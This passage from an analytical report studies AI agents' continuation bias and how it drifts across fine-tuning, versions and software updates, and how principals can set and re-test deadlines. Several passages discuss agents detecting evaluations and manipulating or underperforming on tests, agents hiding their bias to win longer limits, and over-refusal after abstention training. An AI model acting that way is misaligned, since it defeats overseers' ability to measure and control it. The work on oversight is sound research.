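| 100 | 99% | 95% |

The right-hand column assumes that the agent plans ahead with correct expectations about future projects. An agent with a shift of 3 that takes what it wants without planning ahead would spend 5 hours on the first project and 8 on the second, leaving only 2 for the third, which should get 8. The principal would lose 54, twice as much as with no budget.

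Separate runs of a model can produce the same result even if each one is careful. A run working in its own session has no information about the other projects or about the run that gets any hour it saves. If the runs draw on a shared pool in order of arrival, none of them makes the trade-off that cancels the bias. For that, one instance of the model would need to have information on all the projects and divide the hours among them.

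A simple program could also do this if each run requests a number of hours and all the projects are known at the start. With a common shift of 3 hours, the runs request 5, 8 and 11 hours. The total is 9 hours over the budget of 15, so the program subtracts 3 from each request, leaving 2, 5 and 8. The requests have to match how long the runs would otherwise continue, which is uncertain for language models. A run that optimized only for its own project could also exaggerate its request. If every run exaggerated by the same number of hours, the program would remove the exaggeration along with the bias, but if only some did, they would take hours from the others.

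## Changes in persistence after fine-tuning and between versions

Deadlines, menus and shared budgets all work less well if the agent's bias changes after the principal has set them. A deployed agent's bias can change in three ways. The developer may fine-tune or replace the model. Someone may change the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, its tools or the way it summarises a long history. Or the model and software may stay the same while the principal gives the agent different work.

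To tell which of these caused a change, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other two fixed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) does this for the weights. It replaces the model behind an agent without changing the information stored outside the model, and counts a difference as drift only if it is larger than the variation between reloads of the same model. The agents' statements about their commitments showed no drift in any condition, but their decisions drifted significantly. Although the experiment measured compliance rather than persistence, it is a reason not to rely on a new version's assurance that it will stop on time.

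### Before and after training

Few researchers have run the same stopping test before and after a change to a model, and none of the experiments below did so on successive releases from a major developer. The most direct measurement comes from *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of agents that use websites. The researchers trained an agent on short episodes of one or two basic operations, then gave it whole tasks. Its median run fell from 40 steps to 8 on the benchmark WebArena-Lite, and from 80 to 9 and 100 to 14 on two others. The untrained agent had reached the 40-step limit in 56 per cent of the WebArena-Lite runs, so the fall there might have been larger without the limit.

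In a second version, the researchers left out the last step of each training episode, in which the agent declares that it is done. That agent reached its 40-step limit in 96 per cent of runs, both on WebArena-Lite and on tasks kept out of training. This small difference in the training examples determined whether the agent stopped almost at once or hardly ever.

The longer runs added very little. On WebArena-Lite, the agent that kept going succeeded on 22.5 per cent of tasks and the one that stopped early on 20.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither had learned to combine the basic operations into a whole task. The study's own system, MiniWebAgent, did this well enough to succeed on 36.4 per cent. A principal who knew this would have wanted the longer-running agent to stop early.

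Other before-and-after tests measure whether a model attempts a question at all, which is related to persistence but leaves out how long it works. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning that teaches them to abstain when they can't answer. After this training, Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 49.1 to 22.7 per cent. Before the training, it had correctly answered 43.2 per cent of the answerable questions it now declined. The training had mostly made it more willing to give up, without making it much better at judging when to. Abstain-R1 3B abstained correctly almost as often and still attempted 73.1 per cent of the answerable questions, so the side effect can be much smaller.

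Training can also make models less likely to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four models on three sets of unanswerable problems before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. All four refused less often afterwards. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed the Tülu models through the stages of their training. Their ability to abstain on questions with missing information dropped sharply after they learned from example answers, and declined again after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. This last stage changed how the models handled questions without clear answers, even though it rewarded only a narrow set of tasks that had them.

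Narrow training doesn't always generalise like this. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) fine-tuned a robot-control model to stay still when the input wasn't a task. The robot still started moving every time an instruction named an object that wasn't there. Results also varied widely between three training runs with different random seeds, even on the inputs the training was meant to cover. Depending on the condition, the first model stayed still 87.5 to 100 per cent of the time, the second 1 to 57 per cent and the third 25 to 81 per cent. If language models behave similarly, a developer who repeats a training recipe may not get the same stopping behaviour.

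### How training moves the bias

Rewarding an agent only for finished tasks gives it a continuation bias because the reward leaves out the cost of running time. In the earlier example, a good project returned twice as much on average as the safe alternative, which made the principal's benefit-cost ratio η equal to 1. Suppose that training counts only a fraction c of the cost. An agent that fully adopted the reward as its preference would have

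β = 2/c − 1.

If the training reward includes half the cost, β is 3 and the over-run is 66 minutes. If it includes a tenth, β is 19 and the over-run is 2.9 hours. If it includes none, the agent never has a reason to stop, because another attempt always has some chance of earning the reward and carries no penalty. Actual models don't follow their reward this closely, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

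Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, suspect this mechanism in coding agents. They added obstacles, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change, to software repairs that an agent could normally complete. They then marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help, which came after about 7.5 steps on average. Nearly all the runs that needed outside help reached that point, but about a third of them continued until they had used all 80 steps. All eight model configurations were finished products, with no version trained under a different reward for comparison, so the study shows that agents persisted too long but does not test whether this mechanism was the reason.

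A penalty for giving up has a similar effect if the agent can avoid it by reaching the step limit. Suppose training deducts 0.05 for each step and 0.20 for giving up, but nothing extra for reaching the limit. On a hopeless task with three steps left, the agent loses 0.15 by continuing to the limit and 0.20 by giving up, so it continues. With ten steps left, it would lose 0.50 by continuing, so it gives up. If the developer raises the penalty for giving up to 0.60, the agent continues in that case too.

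Training can make an agent ask for help less often in the same way. If nobody is present during training to answer questions, asking one uses up a step and earns no reward. If human raters prefer an agent that checks with them, it would learn to ask more often and might wait for permission it doesn't need.

The length of training runs also affects when an agent stops. The web agent learned from episodes that ended after one or two operations, and it then ended whole tasks after about as many steps as an easy task would need. The effect of a step limit during training is harder to predict. If unfinished runs earn no reward, a tight limit favors finishing sooner, which the agent could do by working faster or by declaring success too early. If a developer later raises the limit, the agent will have had no practice deciding whether to stop at steps past the old limit.

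Developers can include the missing cases in the reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* describes a reward of 1 for admitting that an unanswerable problem has no answer and 0 for trying to answer it, in addition to the usual reward for correct answers. To correct persistence in the same way, developers could add hopeless projects to the training tasks and reward the agent for dropping them. Trust-Align's results show that such a correction can go too far.

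### Different conduct from the same weights

Chen and colleagues also changed the software without changing the models. They gave the agents a tool for handing a problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the whole budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved a great deal, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and hardly changed. Some agents also handed over problems that would have cleared up by themselves. Since the agents received the tool and the instructions together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

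For the Qwen model, the researchers added an external monitor. When it detected the pattern of evidence for an obstacle, it prompted the agent to review the remaining work. On a separate set of tasks, the success rate once the obstacle was gone rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. Both changes are as large as many that people attribute to a new model.

Much smaller changes can also affect persistence. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long runs the model occasionally cuts its work short or suggests a new session, most often when the software shows it a countdown of its remaining context. The guide advises hiding the countdown. For the next version, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends a long instruction against stopping early, and attributes much of the instruction's effect to its opening, which tells the model that the user isn't watching.

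The sample prompt for long sessions in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes the line "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining." Instructions like this suit work that the agent can finish, but an operator who copied the line into a research agent's standing instructions might bias the agent toward continuing hopeless projects without changing the model's weights.

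A software update can change when an agent stops, and the user may not notice. A November 2026 update to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code narrowed a check on the use of the account's email address, so that other commands and scheduled runs no longer stop to wait for an answer (Anthropic, 2026). Runs that used to pause there would now continue, even with the same model and task.

Upgrading the model can also change the software around it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Claude Code adds an instruction about delegating work when it runs that model with the standard system prompt. A user who moved to Opus 5 and saw longer runs therefore couldn't attribute all of the difference to the model's weights.

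An agent's rate of wrongly going ahead can change with its mix of tasks, even if the model and software stay the same. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead far more often on impossible retail and airline tasks than on impossible function-calling tasks. If retail and airline tasks grew from a tenth to half of the impossible tasks a principal gave it, its overall rate of wrongly going ahead would rise from 36 to 64 per cent.

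### What developers report about their own models

Official prompting guides provide indirect evidence of how persistence changes between releases. They describe what developers have seen in testing and what customers should correct, but they rarely report how often these behaviors occur.

OpenAI's advice has shifted between encouraging persistence and limiting it. Its coding cheatsheet for GPT-5 describes the model as thorough in gathering context by default and suggests giving it a tool-call budget. The *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* describes the same model as sometimes too deferential and recommends instructions to persist. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes prompts for both problems. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks early and advises customers moving from GPT-5 to emphasize persistence. For GPT-5.5, which follows instructions more literally,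 OpenAI tells developers to define stopping rules for long-running work.

Anthropic's guides show that the tendency to do more than the user asked also changes between versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several earlier models, Anthropic told customers who missed the extra effort of previous versions to request it explicitly. *Prompting best practices*, by contrast, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as tending to add unnecessary files and features. Opus 5 can also widen a task without being asked.

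Anthropic describes early stopping in Fable 5 as rare. It advises customers to prompt Fable 5.1 to finish complex unattended work, because the model sometimes announces the next step instead of taking it. It lists finishing long tasks among the differences between the two versions. This suggests that early stopping became more common, but the change could be small, since there are no rates from the same test on both models. Fable 5.1 also sometimes adds fixes and tests that nobody requested, so the same version can need both prompts to continue and limits on what it adds.

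Adding extra features is weaker evidence of a continuation bias than refusing to abandon a failing project. An agent that keeps tidying code after completing the requested work has gone past the point where the principal would stop, but it may still give up promptly when a task is impossible.

Older prompts complicate the comparison. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, which go out of date as models improve. For example, Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so an earlier model's instruction to verify everything makes it check too much. If a user upgrades and keeps the old prompt, the behavior they see reflects both the new model and the outdated instruction.

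Developers' safety reports compare successive models more systematically, but on questions other than persistence. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model shows less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. That is relevant to whether an agent stays within its assigned scope, but an agent can do so and still work too long.

Benchmarks that rank many models don't show how an update alone changes persistence. In *DeployBench*, GPT-5.4-Mini ended its own runs more often than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4-Mini has the higher version number, but it is also a smaller product with a different purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update. The comparison is more useful to a principal considering a switch between those two models. Changing suppliers could also have a large effect. In *BABA-Bench*, Gemini 3.7 Flash took an average of 46 steps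 per case, while Muse Spark 1.2 used all 150 available steps in a third of its runs.

### Jumps and slow changes

A user who moves from one fixed version of a model to the next gets any change in the weights all at once. The change can be large, as it was for the web agent after a single round of training. Nobody has published a long enough series of comparable tests to show whether changes between major releases follow a trend. The prompting guides give no sign of a steady trend, since the same developers have asked for more persistence in one version and less in another.

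A changing mix of tasks can instead move the average over-run a little each week. Frequent software updates can produce either pattern, and a user who sees only the product's name may be unable to tell an update from new weights. *Claude Code Users Measured a 67% Drop in Thinking Depth Since February*, a news article, describes one developer's logs from January to March 2026, in which Claude Code tried more and more often to stop before completing required steps. The logs cover one user's ordinary work, so it's unclear from them whether the model, its settings or the tasks had changed, but drift might look like this to a customer.

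### Why overall scores can miss the change

If an agent cannot complete a task, a benchmark that records only success gives it the same score whether it stops after eight steps or eighty. Such a benchmark would show little difference between the two versions of the web agent, whose success rates were nearly the same although one typically ran five times as long as the other. Anthropic likewise found that instructing Fable 5.1 to leave out unrequested additions reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success.

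Average run length can be misleading too. Suppose a model spends 40 steps on each task, whether solvable or hopeless, and its successor spends 20 on each solvable task and 60 on each hopeless one. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is still 40, although the new version is worse on both.

Broad safety scores combine even more kinds of conduct. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model did better overall than Sonnet 4.6 on an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse. The overall score could easily have improved even if over-running had increased moderately, and the audit may not have measured over-running at all.

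A developer would be more likely to detect a change with a test like Chen and colleagues', which counts the steps an agent takes after it has enough evidence. The test also includes errors that go away on a retry, so an agent that gives up at the first error does badly. The developer could measure the size and direction of a change by running the same tasks with the same software on each version.

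Even that result might not hold in use if the model recognises the test. Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it may be under evaluation, and tests and real use appear to be largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects of this on behaviour. But if a newer version is better at recognising tests, its score could improve even though it persists just as long in ordinary work.

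## Resetting the cutoff when the bias moves

If a principal tests an agent, sets a cutoff and then accepts every update, her test result will soon come from a model she no longer uses. She has to decide how much each update should lower her confidence in that result, and when to test again.

### What untested updates do to a cap

The one-decision model, with squared losses and a state spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives a rough answer: the best common cap is 1 − √E[k²], where k is the agent's shift. Suppose a test estimates the shift at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. Then E[k²] is the square of the estimate plus the square of the standard error, or 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the cap is about 0.776.

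Now let every update add an independent random step to the shift, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate stays at 0.2, but each step adds 0.01 to the variance. After n untested updates the cap is

c = 1 − √(0.05 + 0.01n),

which is 0.70 after four updates and 0.61 after ten. If the range from 0 to 1 stands for ten hours of work, the deadline falls from 7 hours 46 minutes to 7 hours, and then to 6 hours 8 minutes.

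This is an uncalibrated illustration. Nobody has measured the step size for any language model, and the steps may not be independent. A developer correcting a known fault would also push the bias in one direction.

The formula is exact only if every possible shift lies between −(1 − c) and c. For shifts outside that range, it exaggerates the harm from a looser cap. If the steps follow a normal distribution, the chance of a shift outside the range is 2.5 per cent after four updates and about 14 per cent after ten. The true best cap is still 0.70 after four updates, but it is 0.65 after ten. The formula also puts the cap below 1/2 after more than twenty updates. The true best cap never falls that low, because 1/2 is the action the principal would choose if she ignored the agent's information.

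Random steps can also reverse the bias. The chance that the agent wants to stop earlier than the principal does is 2 per cent at the time of the test, 19 per cent after four updates and 27 per cent after ten. A tighter cap does not correct an agent that stops too early, so the principal has more reason to add a minimum as untested updates accumulate.

### Why regular testing leaves some doubt

Testing at every update keeps the uncertainty from growing, but can't remove it. Let P be the variance of the principal's estimate just after a test. The next update adds σ², and she then runs another test whose error has variance m². Combining two independent pieces of evidence means adding their precisions, which are the reciprocals of their variances. In the long run each test removes exactly as much uncertainty as an update adds, so

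1/P = 1/(P + σ²) + 1/m².

The solution is

P = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²m²))/2.

With σ = 0.1 and m = 0.2, P is 0.0156 and the standard error stays near 0.125. Because the agent drifts, she is about as uncertain after a hundred tests as after five. If the agent never changed, three tests would bring the error below 0.125, and a hundred would reduce it to 0.02.

She can use the same calculation to decide how quickly to discount old results. Her best estimate gives 39 per cent of the weight to the latest test and 61 per cent to the previous estimate, so a test from five updates ago counts for about 3 per cent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, suggests damping changes in an agent's reputation so that tasks don't pass back and forth between agents after every failure. If the principal knew σ and m, she could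 calculate how much damping to use.

The table shows what happens if she tests less often. The caps assume that her estimate of the shift is still 0.2.

| Updates between tests | Standard error after a test | Standard error before the next test | Cap after a test | Cap before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.254 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

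Using four times as many trial tasks per test halves m to 0.1 but lowers the long-run standard error only from 0.125 to 0.079, because the bias still drifts as much between tests.

The calculation also treats the test's errors as random. If the agent always stops a little sooner under test than at work, the estimate will be too low by that amount however many tests the principal runs. This could happen if the agent detects the test and manipulates the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites the possibility that models will increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing as a reason the company can't guarantee it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models.

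### When the bias jumps

A new version may change the bias all at once, as a single round of training did for the web agent that learned from short episodes. The weights of 39 and 61 per cent are then wrong, because they are valid only if the agent still behaves much as it did in the old record.

Suppose the principal has tested at every update and her estimate of the shift is 0.2. A new version raises the shift to 0.4, for which the right cap is 0.60, and her first test of it happens to give the correct reading. If she averages that reading with her old record, her estimate is 0.28 and her cap is 0.70. If she discards the record and uses only the new test, allowing for its error, her cap is 0.58.

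She can't rely on the reading to detect a jump, because ordinary drift and test error would put more than four readings in ten at least that far from 0.2. She should instead distrust the old record when she learns that the developer has replaced or retrained the model. But if only the version number has changed and the new model behaves like the old one, discarding the record wastes good evidence and makes the cap too sensitive to one noisy test.

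Before she tests the new version, she may be willing to assume only that its shift is at most 0.4. She can then set the cap for a shift of 0.4, because preparing for the largest upward bias also covers every smaller one, as *Delegation without Priors* shows for its worst-case rule. The table gives her average loss if the shift is still 0.2 and if it has risen to 0.4.

| Cap | Basis | Loss if the shift is still 0.2 | Loss if it is now 0.4 |
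|---|---|---|---|
| 0.764 | Old estimate and its error | 0.0296 | 0.0840 |
| 0.69 | Compromise | 0.0322 | 0.0777 |
| 0.60 | Bound of 0.4 | 0.0400 | 0.0747 |

The bound gives the smallest loss in the worse case, so it is safer than the average. But if the new version resembles the old one, her loss is about a third larger under the bound than under the old cap. The compromise stays within 0.003 of the best possible cap in both cases. A strict bound therefore makes most sense for the short period before the first test, or for work where a long over-run would be especially harmful.

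Developers also have to decide which evidence still applies to a new model. Anthropic writes in its policy that a developer might provide one risk analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. A shared analysis of persistence is reasonable only if someone has checked that the models in the category stop at similar times.

### Why the principal may break her own rule

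When the bias is known, Guo's cutoff is time-consistent, so the principal never wants to change it once the work has begun. New information can change her view of the project but not of the bias, because both parties' benefit-cost ratios are fixed.

An unknown bias alone doesn't give the principal a reason to change a plain deadline later. If she reconsiders it halfway through, the agents that have already stopped no longer matter, and for the rest she weighs the same future gains and costs as she did at the start. The original deadline is therefore still best, provided she has learned only that the agent is still working without success.

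The best deadline can change when the principal learns about the bias from elsewhere, for example from another project by the same model. In the case where the prior is 1/4 or 3/4 and half of all models have β = 20, the best deadline was 2.73 hours. Suppose the same model is working on two projects under that limit, one started slightly later. If the older project reaches the deadline without a success, the chance that the model is strongly biased rises from 50 to 78 per cent, and the best deadline for the newer project falls to 2.52 hours. If the newer project has already been running for 2.6 hours, the principal would like to stop it immediately, although she had allowed it another eight minutes. If the model had instead dropped the older project at 1.30 hours, she would know that it had no bias and would like to extend the newer project's deadline to 3.50 hours.

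Drift makes this a permanent problem, because each update makes earlier conclusions about the bias less reliable and each test leads to new conclusions. The principal may have to change her behaviour more if the bias reverses. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that she needs commitment to carry out the best rule for an agent biased toward early action, so she may start with a self-enforcing rule and later need one that requires commitment.

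### Agents that anticipate the revision

If the principal revises her limits, an agent with a strong bias can gain by hiding it. In the same example, a model with β = 20 has worked on the poorer project for 1.30 hours without success. If it stops now, the principal will conclude that it is unbiased and allow 3.50 hours on later projects, compared with 2.52 hours if it continues to the deadline.

The model loses 1.20 on the present project by stopping and gains 0.375 on each later project from the longer deadline, both measured in units of its own return from the safe alternative. It would therefore do better to stop if it expected at least four more projects, assuming that she kept the longer deadline and that it didn't discount between projects. If it stopped for this reason, she would have given the longest deadline to the agent that should have the shortest.

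Economists call this the ratchet effect, as when a worker holds back because good results would raise next year's quota. Shin and Strausz's *Delegation and Dynamic Incentives* finds that delegation can weaken the effect by creating further private information, which makes it easier for the principal to learn the agent's lasting characteristics. But part of this remedy works by reducing an inefficient agent's temptation to collect a payment and then quit. That part wouldn't apply to an unpaid language model, which has no equivalent temptation.

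A model that gets no information about its future limits has no reason to behave this way in a single run. It could still learn to if training rewarded the behaviour across many runs, and it might do so deliberately if it recognised a test. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which frontier models detected evaluations and deliberately underperformed, so the possibility is not only theoretical.

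The principal could promise not to revise her limits, but then she would have to ignore what she learns about a changing agent. Breaking that promise may be worse than never making it. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) studies a decision maker who evaluates an agent as evidence arrives at random and weaker agents drop out. In that model, setting a deadline without committing to it strictly lowers the decision maker's payoff. The decision maker is choosing whether to approve the agent, not how long it should work, so the result applies only indirectly to cutoffs.

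The principal could partly solve this by committing to apply new limits only to projects that start after a revision, leaving the limits on running projects unchanged. In the example with two projects, she would lose a little by letting the newer one run eight minutes too long, but the agent could plan its work around a fixed deadline. The agent would still have an incentive to hide a bias, since that incentive comes from the limits on later projects.

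A principal might use those later limits as a reward, an idea drawn from models of changing preferences. In Guo and Hörner (2015), *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, the agent's value switches at random between two levels, and the designer uses future allocations to get the agent to reveal its current value. A principal might let an agent run longer now in return for a shorter deadline next time. Guo and Hörner find that efficiency declines over time, which does not happen when payments are possible. The method also assumes that the reporting agent will still be there for the later allocation and will care about it, which is doubtful when a developer may replace the model before the next project.

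*Dynamic Delegation*, a paper co-written by Liang Zhong, does study replacement, with a principal who delegates to a new agent in every period. Each agent wants less experimentation than the principal, the opposite of a continuation bias, because the principal benefits from what later agents can do with the knowledge. Neither model covers a continuation bias that changes for reasons outside the control of both principal and agent.

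### What each response costs

The cap example shows how much the principal could gain from different responses to four untested updates. The losses below are calculated for normally distributed steps and exclude the cost of the response.

| Response | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the cap at 0.776 | 0.0483 |
| Tighten the cap to 0.70 | 0.0467 |
| Run an error-free test, then set the best cap | 0.0398 |
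| Stay on the version that she tested | 0.0332 |

**Tightening the cap** requires no new data and can happen automatically at each update. It achieves only about a fifth of what a perfect test would, because it shortens agents' work whether their bias has risen or fallen. A principal could use it as a stopgap and restore the longer limit after a satisfactory test.

**Staying on a fixed version** avoids the drift, so it has the smallest loss in the table. Because the version never changes, each further test also makes the estimate more accurate. But the principal gives up any improvement in the model, and that loss can be larger than the loss from the bias. In the project example with a prior of 1/2, a version that found successes 5 per cent faster would raise the project's value to her by 14 per cent. The developer may also withdraw the old version, and fixed weights don't protect her from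 changes in the surrounding software or in the tasks.

**Testing at every change** makes sense when many projects share the result. Suppose the loss from an outdated limit grows steadily with each untested update. Testing half as often then halves the spending on tests but roughly doubles the average loss from outdated limits. Balancing the two, the best number of updates between tests is proportional to

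√(cost of a test / number of projects per update).

If testing at every update is worthwhile with 400 projects between updates, then testing at every second update is worthwhile with 100. This applies to gradual drift. If she knows the model has been replaced, she should test without waiting for the next scheduled date.

Current rules on reassessing models also combine small and large tests. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers who sign it to run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the full process also applies before a significant update to a model.

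The Code covers systemic risks such as large-scale harm to public safety, and its duties fall on developers, not users. Its triggers are still useful for persistence. These triggers can depend on elapsed time, training compute, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or affordances, meaning what the model's surroundings allow it to do. A trigger tied only to version numbers would miss a larger budget or a new tool.

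**Letting permissions expire** protects a principal who forgets to test. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues propose granting access only when the agent needs it and only for the duration of the task, and withdrawing it automatically if monitoring finds a problem. Their reasons to reconsider a delegation include falling performance, an exhausted budget and a failed check on intermediate work, but not an update to the agent's model. A principal could cover that case by tying the permission to an exact model and software version, so that an untested update couldn't continue the work.

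Expiry causes delay. At the discount rate in the project example, a one-hour pause removes about 10 per cent of the project's remaining value. Changing agents mid-task also wastes some of the work already done, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend considering that loss before switching. If updates arrive every few days, an expiry rule triggered by every update could interrupt long projects more often than it protects them. The principal could let a running project finish on its original version and require a test only before the next project starts.

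**Reviewing the project at the cutoff** instead of ending it avoids setting one deadline for good and bad projects. In the example where half of the agents have β = 20, a reviewer who can tell better projects from poorer ones could review every project still running without success at 1.30 hours, end the poorer ones and let the better ones run to 3.50 hours. Compared with the best common deadline, this saves 3.6 per cent of the full-information value. About 43 per cent of projects need a review, so reviewing is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 8 per cent of a project's average value.

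If she waits until 2.73 hours, she saves only 0.9 per cent, because the poorer projects have already wasted most of the extra time. A cutoff that triggers a review should therefore come earlier than one that ends the work. It also depends less on an accurate estimate of β, because setting it too early wastes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't end a good project.

That advantage disappears if the reviewer approves every request or can judge the project only from the agent's own account. The harm the agent could do while waiting for a decision also matters. Tomašev and colleagues would handle reversible failures automatically, but immediately end the task or call in a person when a failure is irreversible and the stakes are high. Pausing the agent for a review is usually enough if it is only using computing time.

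Reviews also measure the bias in real work, where the agent has less reason to behave as if it were being tested. Each time the reviewer works out when a project should have stopped, the principal gets another observation for her estimate of the bias. She should also review some projects that ended before the cutoff, because reviewing only those that reached it would overstate the bias.
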